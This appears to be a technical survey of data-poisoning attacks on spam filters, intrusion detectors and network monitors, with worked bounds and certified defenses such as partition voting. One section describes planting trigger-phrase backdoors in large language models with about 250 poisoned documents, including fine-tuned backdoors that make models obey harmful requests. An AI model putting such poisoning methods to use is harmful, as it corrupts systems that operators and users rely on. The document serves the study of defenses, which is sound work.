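SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and let N_S(w) and N_H(w) be the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score is:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)]

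A word's score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A word found in 1 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail scores 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare words, so SpamBayes smooths them by pulling each one towards a starting value x:

f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how strongly the score is pulled toward x. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else scores 0.75 instead of 1. After a hundred such messages, it scores 0.995.

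To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of separate statistical tests:

I = (1 + H − S)/2, where H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

S has the same form as H, with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). Here χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of tokens. If all the token scores are close to 1, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the message score I is close to 1. If they are all close to 0, I is close to 0. Conflicting evidence leaves I near 0.5.

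By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as legitimate if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate message marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as a blocked one, because someone who has to search a folder of doubtful mail gets little benefit from the filter.

### The dictionary attack

In this attack model, an organization retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its members receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose the headers, and the organization always labels the attacker's messages as spam. These correct labels make the attack work, because when a message labelled as spam is full of ordinary words, retraining raises the spam score of every one of them.

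The attacker wants the next legitimate message to have the highest possible expected score. Nelson and colleagues derive the optimal attack from two properties of the filter. Adding one word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and the message score never falls when a word's score rises. (They assert the second property without printing a proof.) The attacker therefore never gains by leaving a word out, and each attack message slightly lowers the scores of the words it omits because it increases N_S. The best attack message contains every word that might appear in the victim's mail. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can approximate this by sending a dictionary.

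The attack changes the scores of rare words most. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "escrow" appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. With x at 0.5 and s at 1, its score is 0.05. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.90. The score of the common word from the earlier example, which appears in 1 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail, rises only from 0.09 to 0.23.

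Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on the TREC 2005 collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured its errors on held-out messages. They simulated the optimal attack and also tried two realistic word lists. One was an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other was the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, including slang and common misspellings.

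With 101 attack messages, or 1 percent of the training set, each version made the filter useless for most people. The Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage, while the simulated optimal attack soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

The 1 percent figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 messages, or 2 percent, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. The attacker had therefore supplied roughly 86 percent of the tokens in the training data. Limiting the length of training messages would weaken the attack, although the attacker could respond by sending more messages.

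To block a particular message, the attacker needs only the words likely to appear in it. For a competitor's bid, these might include the names of the company, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this focused attack on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30 percent of the words in a target message changed its classification in 60 percent of cases. When the attacker guessed half the words and used 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

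### Two defenses without a guarantee

Nelson and colleagues tried removing messages that measurably harm the filter. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact, trains one small filter with the suspect message and another without it, then compares their errors on 50 other messages. It averages the results of five such trials, each with different samples. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

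The method failed against the focused attack. That attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, so its damage may not show up on old mail. Nelson and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew the method's cutoff and split the dictionary among many messages so that each message's effect stayed below it.

The other defense adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate the two. The operator trains the filter on half the mail, scores the other half, and sets the thresholds that best distinguish spam from legitimate mail. In the experiment, the filter with these thresholds never classified legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as "unsure". But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker had supplied only 1 percent of the messages.

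### Bounds on the damage after outlier removal

A message containing 90,000 different words looks nothing like ordinary mail, so an operator could discard such outliers before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates how much damage an attacker can still do with messages that pass this check. In its model, the attacker knows the operator's algorithm and all n clean training messages, and adds εn poisoned ones. The operator discards everything outside a permitted region F, then trains a linear classifier on the rest by minimizing the hinge loss. This loss is zero for a message well on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 for any misclassified message.

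The bound comes from comparing the trained filter with any other filter θ that the analyst cares to choose:

loss on clean mail ≤ (average loss of θ on clean mail) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any message in F)

Training finds the filter with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned messages together, so the trained filter's total cannot exceed θ's. Losses are never negative, so the trained filter's loss on the clean messages alone cannot exceed θ's total. θ's loss on each poisoned message is at most its loss on the worst message in F. Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean mail and a loss of 4 on the worst permitted message. An attacker who adds poisoned messages equal to 3 percent of the clean mail can raise the trained filter's average loss on clean mail to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17, so the filter misclassifies at most 17 percent of the clean messages.

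The analyst looks for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The algorithm repeatedly finds the worst permitted message for the current θ and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on it. These messages form an attack. If F is fixed, the training loss this attack causes approaches the bound as the dataset grows. The procedure therefore produces a near-optimal attack and a limit on its effect, which covers the last two of Kloft and Laskov's four steps.

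Steinhardt and colleagues call the bound approximate because it also assumes that errors on future data resemble errors on the clean training data, and that the outlier check does not discard clean examples that matter much to the result. Calculating the bound requires the clean data, which an operator under attack has only in a mix with the attacker's data. They therefore recommend the bound for comparing defenses at the design stage, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed system.

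The results depended heavily on the data. For images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, the bound limited the error rate to 7 percent even when the attacker added 30 percent poisoned images, and no attack tested raised it above 4 percent. This assumes the operator knows the true center of each class. When the operator estimated the centers from poisoned data, an attacker who added 30 percent could shift the centers and raise the error rate from 1 to 40 percent. The digit classifier was still provably safe when the attacker added 5 percent or less.

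The bound was less informative for spam. In a test on 4,137 Enron emails, with about 5,000 words as features, the bound was far above the damage from the best attack the researchers found. The worst case could lie anywhere in between. Text was easier to attack than images in these tests, which Steinhardt and colleagues attribute to the many irrelevant words that an attacker can use without moving a message far from the center of its class.

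Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then tested stronger attacks against five kinds of outlier removal on the Enron data, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). Some of these defenses discard messages far from the center of their class. Others discard messages far from their nearest neighbors, or messages that a model trained on all the data fits badly. Even though the operator removed the most unusual 5 percent of each class, the attacker raised the error rate from 3 to 24 percent by adding 3 percent poisoned messages, about 124 in all.

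The attacker places the poisoned messages close together to get past the detector that checks for near neighbors. Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points can achieve anything a larger variety could, for common linear classifiers and a permitted region that is fixed and convex. The attacker gets past detectors that measure the distance to a class center by calculating the most harmful message within the permitted distance. Earlier attacks ignored these defenses, and all the ones Koh and colleagues tried failed, so an operator who tested outlier removal only against those attacks would have thought it worked.

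Unlike Nelson's attacker, this one knows the test messages in advance and can insert poisoned messages labelled as legitimate. The poisoned messages are also just lists of word counts. A person reading one might see at once that it makes no sense, but nobody reads all the mail used to train a large filter.

Even a tight bound of this kind would not rule out the focused attack, because it limits only the average error. A filter that misclassifies 5 percent of legitimate mail could still block every message from one company.

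### Voting by separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for each prediction. The operator divides the training data into k parts and trains a separate model on each. A hash function turns each item's content into a number that determines its part, so adding or removing other items cannot move it to a different part. The operator classifies a new input by taking the most common answer among the k models.

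An attacker who inserts a training message changes only one part, and so at most one vote. The proof assumes that a single poisoned message gives the attacker full control of the model casting that vote. It makes no difference whether the message contains ten words or 90,000, so the guarantee avoids the problem of counting messages or tokens.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a message is legitimate. Each vote that the attacker switches narrows the gap by two, so ten switches produce a tie at 25 to 25. If the operator counts ties as "legitimate", the result still stands, and the filter tolerates 10 poisoned messages. If ties count as "spam", ten switches are enough to change the result, and the filter tolerates only 9. In general, with n_c votes for the winner c and n_c′ for another answer c′, the number of changes the vote tolerates is:

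ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t))/2⌋

The maximum is over all other answers, and t is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down.

This is a certificate for one prediction, and the proof makes no assumption about how the honest data are distributed. The operator can calculate it from data that may already contain poison. If the actual votes are 35 to 15 and at most 9 of the training messages are poisoned, removing them would not change the answer. The answer could still be wrong, because the models might have been wrong without any attack. Altering an existing message counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion.

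*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors, which are flaws planted during training that cause errors only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The extension assumes that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. Padding an advertisement with good words does affect such models, so voting gives no guarantee against the evasion attacks described earlier.

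More models can tolerate more poisoned items, but each model then has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets: handwritten digits, small color photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs.

| Images | Models | Insertions or removals tolerated, for at least half the test images | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
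| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

The digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. For photographs and traffic signs, using more models lowered both accuracy and the number of poisoned images tolerated, because poorly trained models disagree, which shrinks the winning margin. Nine images are a tiny part of the 50,000 in the photograph collection.

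A vote among k models tolerates the most changes, about k/2, when it is unanimous. Withstanding the 101 messages of the SpamBayes attack would therefore take at least 202 models. If 10,000 messages were divided among them, each model would learn from about 50, which is very few for a filter that has to cover thousands of words.

### Newer certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on simple partition voting by using each training item in several models, according to a fixed pattern. But such gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. If so, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a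 constant factor of optimal, and a large improvement would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

Dropping the assumption that one poisoned item controls a whole model also gives a stronger certificate. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, do this for attackers who can only change labels. They calculate how many labels an attacker has to change to switch each model's vote, then find which votes to switch to change the overall result with the fewest label changes. This is a version of the knapsack problem, small enough here to solve exactly.

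In the example of 50 models, suppose ties count as "legitimate" and the attacker must change at least four labels to switch one vote. Overturning the result takes 11 votes, or at least 44 changed labels, so the filter tolerates 43 changed labels instead of 10. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified up to 26.5 percent more label changes for the median image with 10 models than the older method with 1,000. These results are for extremely wide neural networks, which are easier to analyze mathematically. They do not cover an attacker who writes new messages. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition voting as the state of the art against general poisoning.

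The loss of accuracy remains a problem where data are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. With 100 partitions, simple voting reduced accuracy on one dataset to just over 20 percent. The paper's method brought accuracy back to between 70 and 80 percent. But when an attacker could alter both labels and links, the method gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one change.

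*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) writes the ordinary training procedure as an optimization problem and solves for the worst attack, so the operator does not need partitions or any other change to how the model learns. Such problems can take very long to solve. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier method of this type, for label changes, was practical only with a few hundred training examples.

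*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the voting idea to models that write text. It certifies an AI agent's calls to software tools when 0.5 percent of the training data is poisoned. In tests of practical backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacker's success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent.

### How much of the data an attacker can supply

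All these guarantees require a limit on how much of the training data the attacker contributes. Nelson's attacker could not choose labels, but Gmail users can, by reporting messages as spam or not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein does not say how far any of them shifted the filter.

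Bursztein recommended limiting how much training data any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute, for instance by giving less weight to people who file many reports. This is a practical way to impose the constraint that the proofs assume. But he also described a busy black market in accounts and addresses, which such limits had helped create, so a limit per account restricts an attacker only to the extent that accounts are hard to get.

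He also advised operators to compare each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and to release the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. These checks would probably catch a dictionary attack, but like Reject On Negative Impact, they could miss a focused attack whose target resembles nothing in the test set.

It also matters whether the attacker is limited to a percentage of the training data or to a fixed number of samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examined this for large language models. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models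 are harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of an extract from an ordinary text, the trigger, and a few hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, and found that the outcome still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

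The same pattern appeared when researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that had made a model switch from English to German. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Assuming that an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data can therefore greatly overstate the effort involved. A fixed percentage also cannot serve as a safety limit for models trained this way. For example, it would be false to claim that this model is immune when less than 0.001 percent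 of its training text is poisoned. If the pattern continues, the largest safe percentage shrinks as the training set grows.

This does not refute the bounds for centroid detectors or linear classifiers, which concern other algorithms. In SpamBayes, the attacker's share of the mail does affect a word's score. If the mailbox in the "escrow" example were ten times as large, with the same proportions of spam and legitimate mail, 101 attack messages would raise the word's score to 0.50 instead of 0.90.

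The guarantee from partition voting is already a number of items, so growth in the training set does not weaken it. But the numbers are small, and the 2026 work on text generation reports certificates for up to 9 poisoned examples. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents by simple voting, an operator would need to train at least 500 language models, each on a five-hundredth of the text, and run all of them for every answer.

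## An intrusion detector that keeps relearning normal traffic

The victims in Nelson's attacks retrained SpamBayes perhaps once a week. An intrusion detector may retrain after every request it accepts, so an attacker can work out the effect of one poisoned request before sending the next. Kloft and Laskov analyzed this case for the centroid detector. In the 2012 journal version of their paper, they start from the update rule, derive a bound on the attacker's gain, and test the bound on real exploits. The detector's design is simple, but Kloft and Laskov count two well-known intrusion detectors, PAYL and Anagram, as special cases of it.

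### Center, radius and displacement

The detector starts with a center c₀, the average of n requests known to be harmless, and a radius r. It accepts requests within r of the center and flags all others. It recalculates the center only after accepting a request.

The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov warn that a detector that also learned its radius would give attackers a second thing to poison.

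How far the center moves depends on what the detector remembers. If it keeps every accepted request, the i-th new request x changes the center to:

cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + (x − cᵢ₋₁)/(n + i)

If it keeps a window of only n requests, it has to drop an old one for each new one. It can drop the oldest, a random one, or the one most similar to the newcomer. It can also subtract a copy of the current center, a rule that Kloft and Laskov call average-out:

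cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + (x − cᵢ₋₁)/n

This rule is the easiest to analyze, and the detector doesn't have to store individual requests.

The attacker has an exploit A that lies outside the sphere and wants to move the center until the sphere contains it. Let a be the direction from c₀ to A, written as a vector of length 1. The displacement is the distance the center has moved in that direction, measured in radii:

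Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r

An exploit 1.2 radii from the original center is 0.2 radii outside the boundary, so the detector accepts it once the center has moved 0.2 radii straight towards it.

### The best poisoned request

A poisoned request has no effect unless the detector accepts it, so it has to lie within r of the current center. Write it as x = c + b, where b is no longer than r. Under average-out, it adds (b·a)/(rn) to the displacement. This is largest when b has the full length r and points straight at the exploit, so the optimal request is:

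x = c + ra

The attacker's best request lies on the boundary of the sphere that the detector treats as normal, on the side facing the exploit. The detector would flag a request farther out, and one nearer the center or off to one side would move the sphere less toward the exploit. Each request shifts the sphere slightly, so the attacker can place the next one slightly farther along.

This strategy is greedy, meaning it gains as much as possible at each step without planning ahead. It is also the best strategy over a long attack, because the size of the next step doesn't depend on where the center is. Without that property, a greedy strategy can be poor in the long run. The same argument works for a detector that keeps everything, with n + i in place of n.

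### The cost of moving the center

Suppose the attacker sends all the traffic. If the detector keeps every request, the k-th poisoned request moves the center by 1/(n + k) radii, and i of them move it by:

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because 1/(n + k) is less than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Those areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n), which equals ln(1 + i/n). To reach a displacement D, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) requests.

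With a fixed window, every poisoned request moves the center by the same 1/n. The displacement is exactly i/n, and the attacker needs nD requests. For n = 1,000, the costs are:

| Displacement in radii | Requests if the detector keeps everything | Requests if it keeps a window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 106 | 100 |
| 1 | at least 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | at least 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | at least 147,414 | 5,000 |

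In 2006, Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph proved that the effort an attack requires grows exponentially when the detector keeps all its data. Kloft and Laskov found this result surprisingly optimistic. They gave their own proof of it, then showed that the protection disappears when the detector keeps only a fixed window of data.

A detector that keeps all its old data resists legitimate changes in traffic as strongly as it resists an attack. Suppose a website's redesign moves legitimate traffic to a new center, near enough for the detector to accept the new requests. Under average-out with a window of 1,000, the detector covers 90 percent of the distance to the new center after about 2,300 requests. A detector that has kept a million old requests needs nine million new ones to move as far. Operators retrain to follow such changes, so Kloft and Laskov regard the exponential result as of little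 practical use. A larger window is a compromise, but making it ten times larger slows both the attacker and the adaptation by a factor of ten.

Changing which request the detector drops doesn't help much either. Dropping the oldest one leads to a similar result, and dropping a random one gives i/n on average. Dropping the one most similar to the new request looks more promising because it keeps the window varied, but the attacker can adapt. Under this rule, a new request replaces the stored request it is closest to, so each stored request is surrounded by a cell of points that would replace it. The attacker finds the point in each cell, inside the sphere, that would move the center most, and sends the best of these.

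Kloft and Laskov simulated 500 such requests against a window of 100. Displacement grew linearly, as under average-out, and faster when the data had more dimensions. In two dimensions, the detector did about as well as one that keeps everything, but in 100 dimensions it did worse than average-out.

They explain this with a rough argument about volume. If n equal cells fill a sphere of radius R in d dimensions, each has a radius of about R/n^(1/d). For 100 cells, that is 0.1R in two dimensions but 0.95R in a hundred, where each replacement can gain almost a full radius. Kloft and Laskov needed 250 dimensions to capture 99 percent of the variation in their web requests.

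### When honest traffic pulls the center back

An attacker seldom sends all the traffic, so Kloft and Laskov next assume that a share ν of requests comes from the attacker and the rest are drawn independently from a fixed distribution whose mean is the original center. They also assume, for the moment, that the detector accepts every honest request.

Under average-out, a poisoned request pushes the center forward by 1/n radii. An average honest request lies at the original center, so it pulls the center back by D/n. The expected displacement therefore changes like this:

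E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + ν/n − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)/n

The push stays the same, while the pull grows as the center moves away. They balance when ν = (1 − ν)E(D), which gives the limit:

E(D) = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement rises towards this value, which equals the number of poisoned requests per honest request, and never passes it. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic sends one poisoned request for every 19 honest ones and can expect to move the center by at most 1/19 of a radius, or about 0.053 radii. With a window of 1,000, the expected displacement is 0.032 radii after 1,000 requests from all senders and 0.050 after 3,000, and it hardly changes after that.

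The window size affects only how quickly the center approaches the limit. To move the center by three radii, an attacker would need to control 75 percent of the traffic. An attacker with less cannot expect to move it that far, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than that of a detector that keeps everything, where an attack takes exponentially many requests but can still succeed.

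### Honest requests that the detector rejects

A real detector rejects honest requests that fall outside the sphere. Once an attacker has moved the center toward the exploit, the rejected requests tend to be those on the side away from the exploit, which would have moved the center back the most. The more of them the detector rejects, the easier it is for the attacker to keep moving the center.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second constraint, a limit α on the share of honest requests that the detector may reject. If the false positive rate exceeds α, the operator treats the attack as detected and restores the original center.

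Below that limit, rejections help the attacker in two ways. They remove up to a share α of the honest requests that pull the center back. They can also leave the accepted honest requests leaning towards the exploit, by at most α radii, because no honest request lies more than one radius from the original center. The recursion becomes:

E(Dᵢ₊₁) ≤ E(Dᵢ) + [ν + α(1 − ν)]/n − (1 − ν)(1 − α)E(Dᵢ)/n

Balancing push and pull as before gives:

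E(D) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the bound is 0.05475/0.94525, or about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 without rejections. Let μ = ν + α(1 − ν), the share of all requests that are either poisoned, or honest and rejected. Then (1 − ν)(1 − α) equals 1 − μ, and the bound is μ/(1 − μ), the same expression as before with μ in place of ν. In the worst case, a rejected honest request helps the attacker as much as a poisoned one. An operator who tolerates 5 percent false positives instead of 0.5 percent raises the bound from 0.058 to 0.108.

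This result also requires honest traffic to be symmetric around the original center along the direction of the attack. Otherwise, restoring the center might favor the attacker. Kloft and Laskov limit their analysis here to greedy attackers.

Both bounds extend to kernel methods, which let a centroid detector draw curved boundaries by measuring distances in a transformed space. An attacker may be unable to construct a request that corresponds to the ideal point in that space. In that case the analysis overestimates the attacker, and the guarantee still holds.

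### Twenty exploits against the bound

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. They drew 2,950 of 145,069 requests at random. They used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defenses, to produce 69 attack instances from 20 exploits. They adjusted the attacks to look otherwise like normal requests, for example by inserting the web addresses of a real server.

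In one experiment, the attacker sent all the traffic to a detector that kept a window of 250 requests and replaced the one most similar to each new request. The attacks succeeded after overwriting between 2 and 35 percent of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. (Kloft and Laskov's 2010 preprint gave the lower figure as 0 percent.) The center moved at about half the rate for average-out, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to approximations in building the poisoned requests.

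Finding a string of bytes that best matches a chosen mixture of three-byte runs is NP-hard. But the optimal attack point can always be a combination of the stored requests and the exploit's direction, so the attacker can splice together pieces of ordinary requests in roughly the right proportions. The spliced requests can be suspiciously long. To keep the server from reporting an error, the attacker can put the spliced text where the server ignores it, such as in the body of a request that needs no body.

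For the limited attacker, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each exploit lay outside the boundary of a detector trained on 1,000 requests, with the radius set for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for ν gives the critical share, D/(1 + D), which is the smallest share of traffic with which the attacker can expect to succeed. Five of the 20 exploits show the range:

| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary, in radii | Critical share of traffic |
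|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the exploits have critical shares between 13.2 and 15.2 percent. An operator who limited every attacker to 10 percent of the traffic would be protected, in expectation, against those fifteen but not the other five.

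The distances are so small that it hardly matters whether the number of requests an attacker needs grows exponentially or linearly with distance. An attacker who sent all the traffic could reach the farthest exploit with 179 requests if the detector used a window of 1,000. If the detector kept everything, the minimum would rise only to about 196. Nelson and Joseph's result shows that large displacements take a very large number of requests, but none of these exploits needs a large displacement.

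Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks at both ends of the range. The attack for the WebDAV exploit, predicted to need 15.2 percent of the traffic, failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16. The attack for the WebAdmin exploit, predicted to need 5.5 percent, failed with 4.5 percent and succeeded with 6.

These predictions come from the simpler formula, which ignores rejected honest requests. With the false positive limit of 0.5 percent that Kloft and Laskov chose, the fuller bound gives 14.8 and 5.0 percent. The failed attacks used less than these percentages, so the results agree with both versions. The experiments cover two exploits on one institute's traffic, and the simulation drew honest requests repeatedly from a fixed pool, as the theorem assumes.

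An attacker whose exploit is this close to the boundary may not need to poison the detector. They could instead pad the request with ordinary-looking bytes, which is an evasion attack that the theorem doesn't cover. Disguising an exploit perfectly is NP-hard in this representation, but Kloft and Laskov note that other researchers had found approximations that work well enough in practice when the runs of bytes are short.

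### Traffic that drifts

The recursion assumes that honest requests, which pull the center back, always average c₀. If their average moves h radii towards the exploit, the limit becomes h + ν/(1 − ν). Without drift, an attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can expect to move the center by 0.053 radii, just short of the 0.058 needed for the WebAdmin exploit. A drift of 0.006 radii towards the exploit would make up the difference. Drift in another direction could make the attack harder, but the operator can't control how traffic changes.

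Drift also interferes with the limit on false positives. After a website redesign, a detector that isn't under attack may reject many legitimate requests because its center is out of date. The false positive rate then exceeds the limit, and the detector returns to an even older center just when it most needs updating. The operator can't tell from the rate alone whether the cause is an attack or a redesign.

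### Measuring and limiting the attacker's share

On a busy website, an attacker may have to send a very large number of requests to make up 15 percent of the traffic, and Kloft and Laskov expect this to deter attackers. But on a site with only 1,000 honest requests a day, 179 poisoned ones are enough for the WebDAV exploit. Limiting the requests from each internet address, like the limits on email accounts described earlier, works only if addresses are hard to get.

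An attacker's average share of traffic can also hide a vulnerable period. Suppose an attacker sends 50 requests an hour while honest users send 950. With a 5 percent share, the attacker moves the center until it settles near 0.053 radii. At night, honest traffic falls to 150 requests an hour, so the attacker's share rises to 25 percent and the limit on displacement rises to 0.33. With a window of 1,000, the expected displacement reaches 0.179 after about 800 requests, or four hours. The operator must therefore enforce the limit on the attacker's share over periods that are short compared with the time the window takes to turn over.

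### Averages and single runs

The bounds limit the average displacement over many runs. In any one run, the center also shifts with the honest requests that happen to arrive. The attacker always knows where the center is and can wait for a favorable moment to send the exploit.

Kloft and Laskov also bounded the variance. For a 5 percent attacker and a window of 1,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.024 radii around a mean of 0.053, if rejected honest requests are ignored. The center could then occasionally pass 0.058, even though 5 percent is below the critical share for the WebAdmin exploit. With a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.0024. They used a window of that size to simulate a 5 percent attacker on artificial data, and the displacement followed the theory closely.

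A larger window helps less once the detector rejects honest requests, because the variance bound then has a term that depends on α and doesn't shrink as the window grows. For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, that term alone allows a standard deviation of 0.024.

### Suspending the updates

A limit on false positives works only if the operator can measure them. Kloft and Laskov's experiments used 500 held-out requests known to be harmless, so a limit of 0.5 percent meant two or three rejected requests. A deployed detector has no such labels for current traffic. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new requests, perhaps for 24 hours, until there are enough for a reliable estimate, before the detector learns from them. This gives the operator time to investigate alarms, but with a 24-hour wait the detector is always at least a day behind.

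The right limit is also hard to choose, because the detector hardly ever updates if the limit is too low, and an attack can go unnoticed if it is too high. Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5 percent by running the WebDAV attack with different shares of the traffic and recording the highest false positive rate within 10,000 steps.

The vandal described earlier, who only wants to stop the learning, may succeed by sending junk requests that the operator mistakes for unusual but honest traffic. The vandal doesn't need to get an exploit past the detector or move the center far. While the detector stays frozen, it rejects more and more honest requests as traffic changes, which may keep its false positive rate above the limit. An operator can break this cycle by retraining on traffic that someone has checked by hand, but that brings back the manual work that automatic updates were meant to save.

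### Poisoning a monitor of total traffic

The share ν makes sense when each request comes either from the attacker or from someone else. It doesn't fit a monitor that records the total traffic on each network link, because every measurement can include traffic from both. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) separate these cases in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which has the same title as the NIST report. In an insertion model, the attacker has full control over a limited number of data points. In an alteration model, the attacker can change every data point, but only by a limited amount.

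Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied the second kind of poisoning in *Antidote*. Their target was a monitor for large networks that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The monitor treats these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them. Huang and colleagues describe the test on Abilene, a backbone network, where each measurement has 54 coordinates, one for the traffic volume on each link.

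The attacker plans to flood one route through the network in a denial-of-service attack. During training, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, to that route, which makes its traffic vary more. PCA models normal traffic using the directions of greatest variation, so the chaff tilts the model towards that route and the later flood looks less unusual. The attacker can't remove other people's traffic, falsify the measurements or exceed a link's capacity.

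Huang and colleagues report that, without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67 percent of floods. It missed 28 percent after a week of chaff that raised the average volume on the affected links by 10 percent. The attacker who added this chaff knew only the current traffic at the point where it entered the network. The researchers also tested an attacker who added chaff at random and one who knew all present and future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but the test shows how effective this kind of attack could be.

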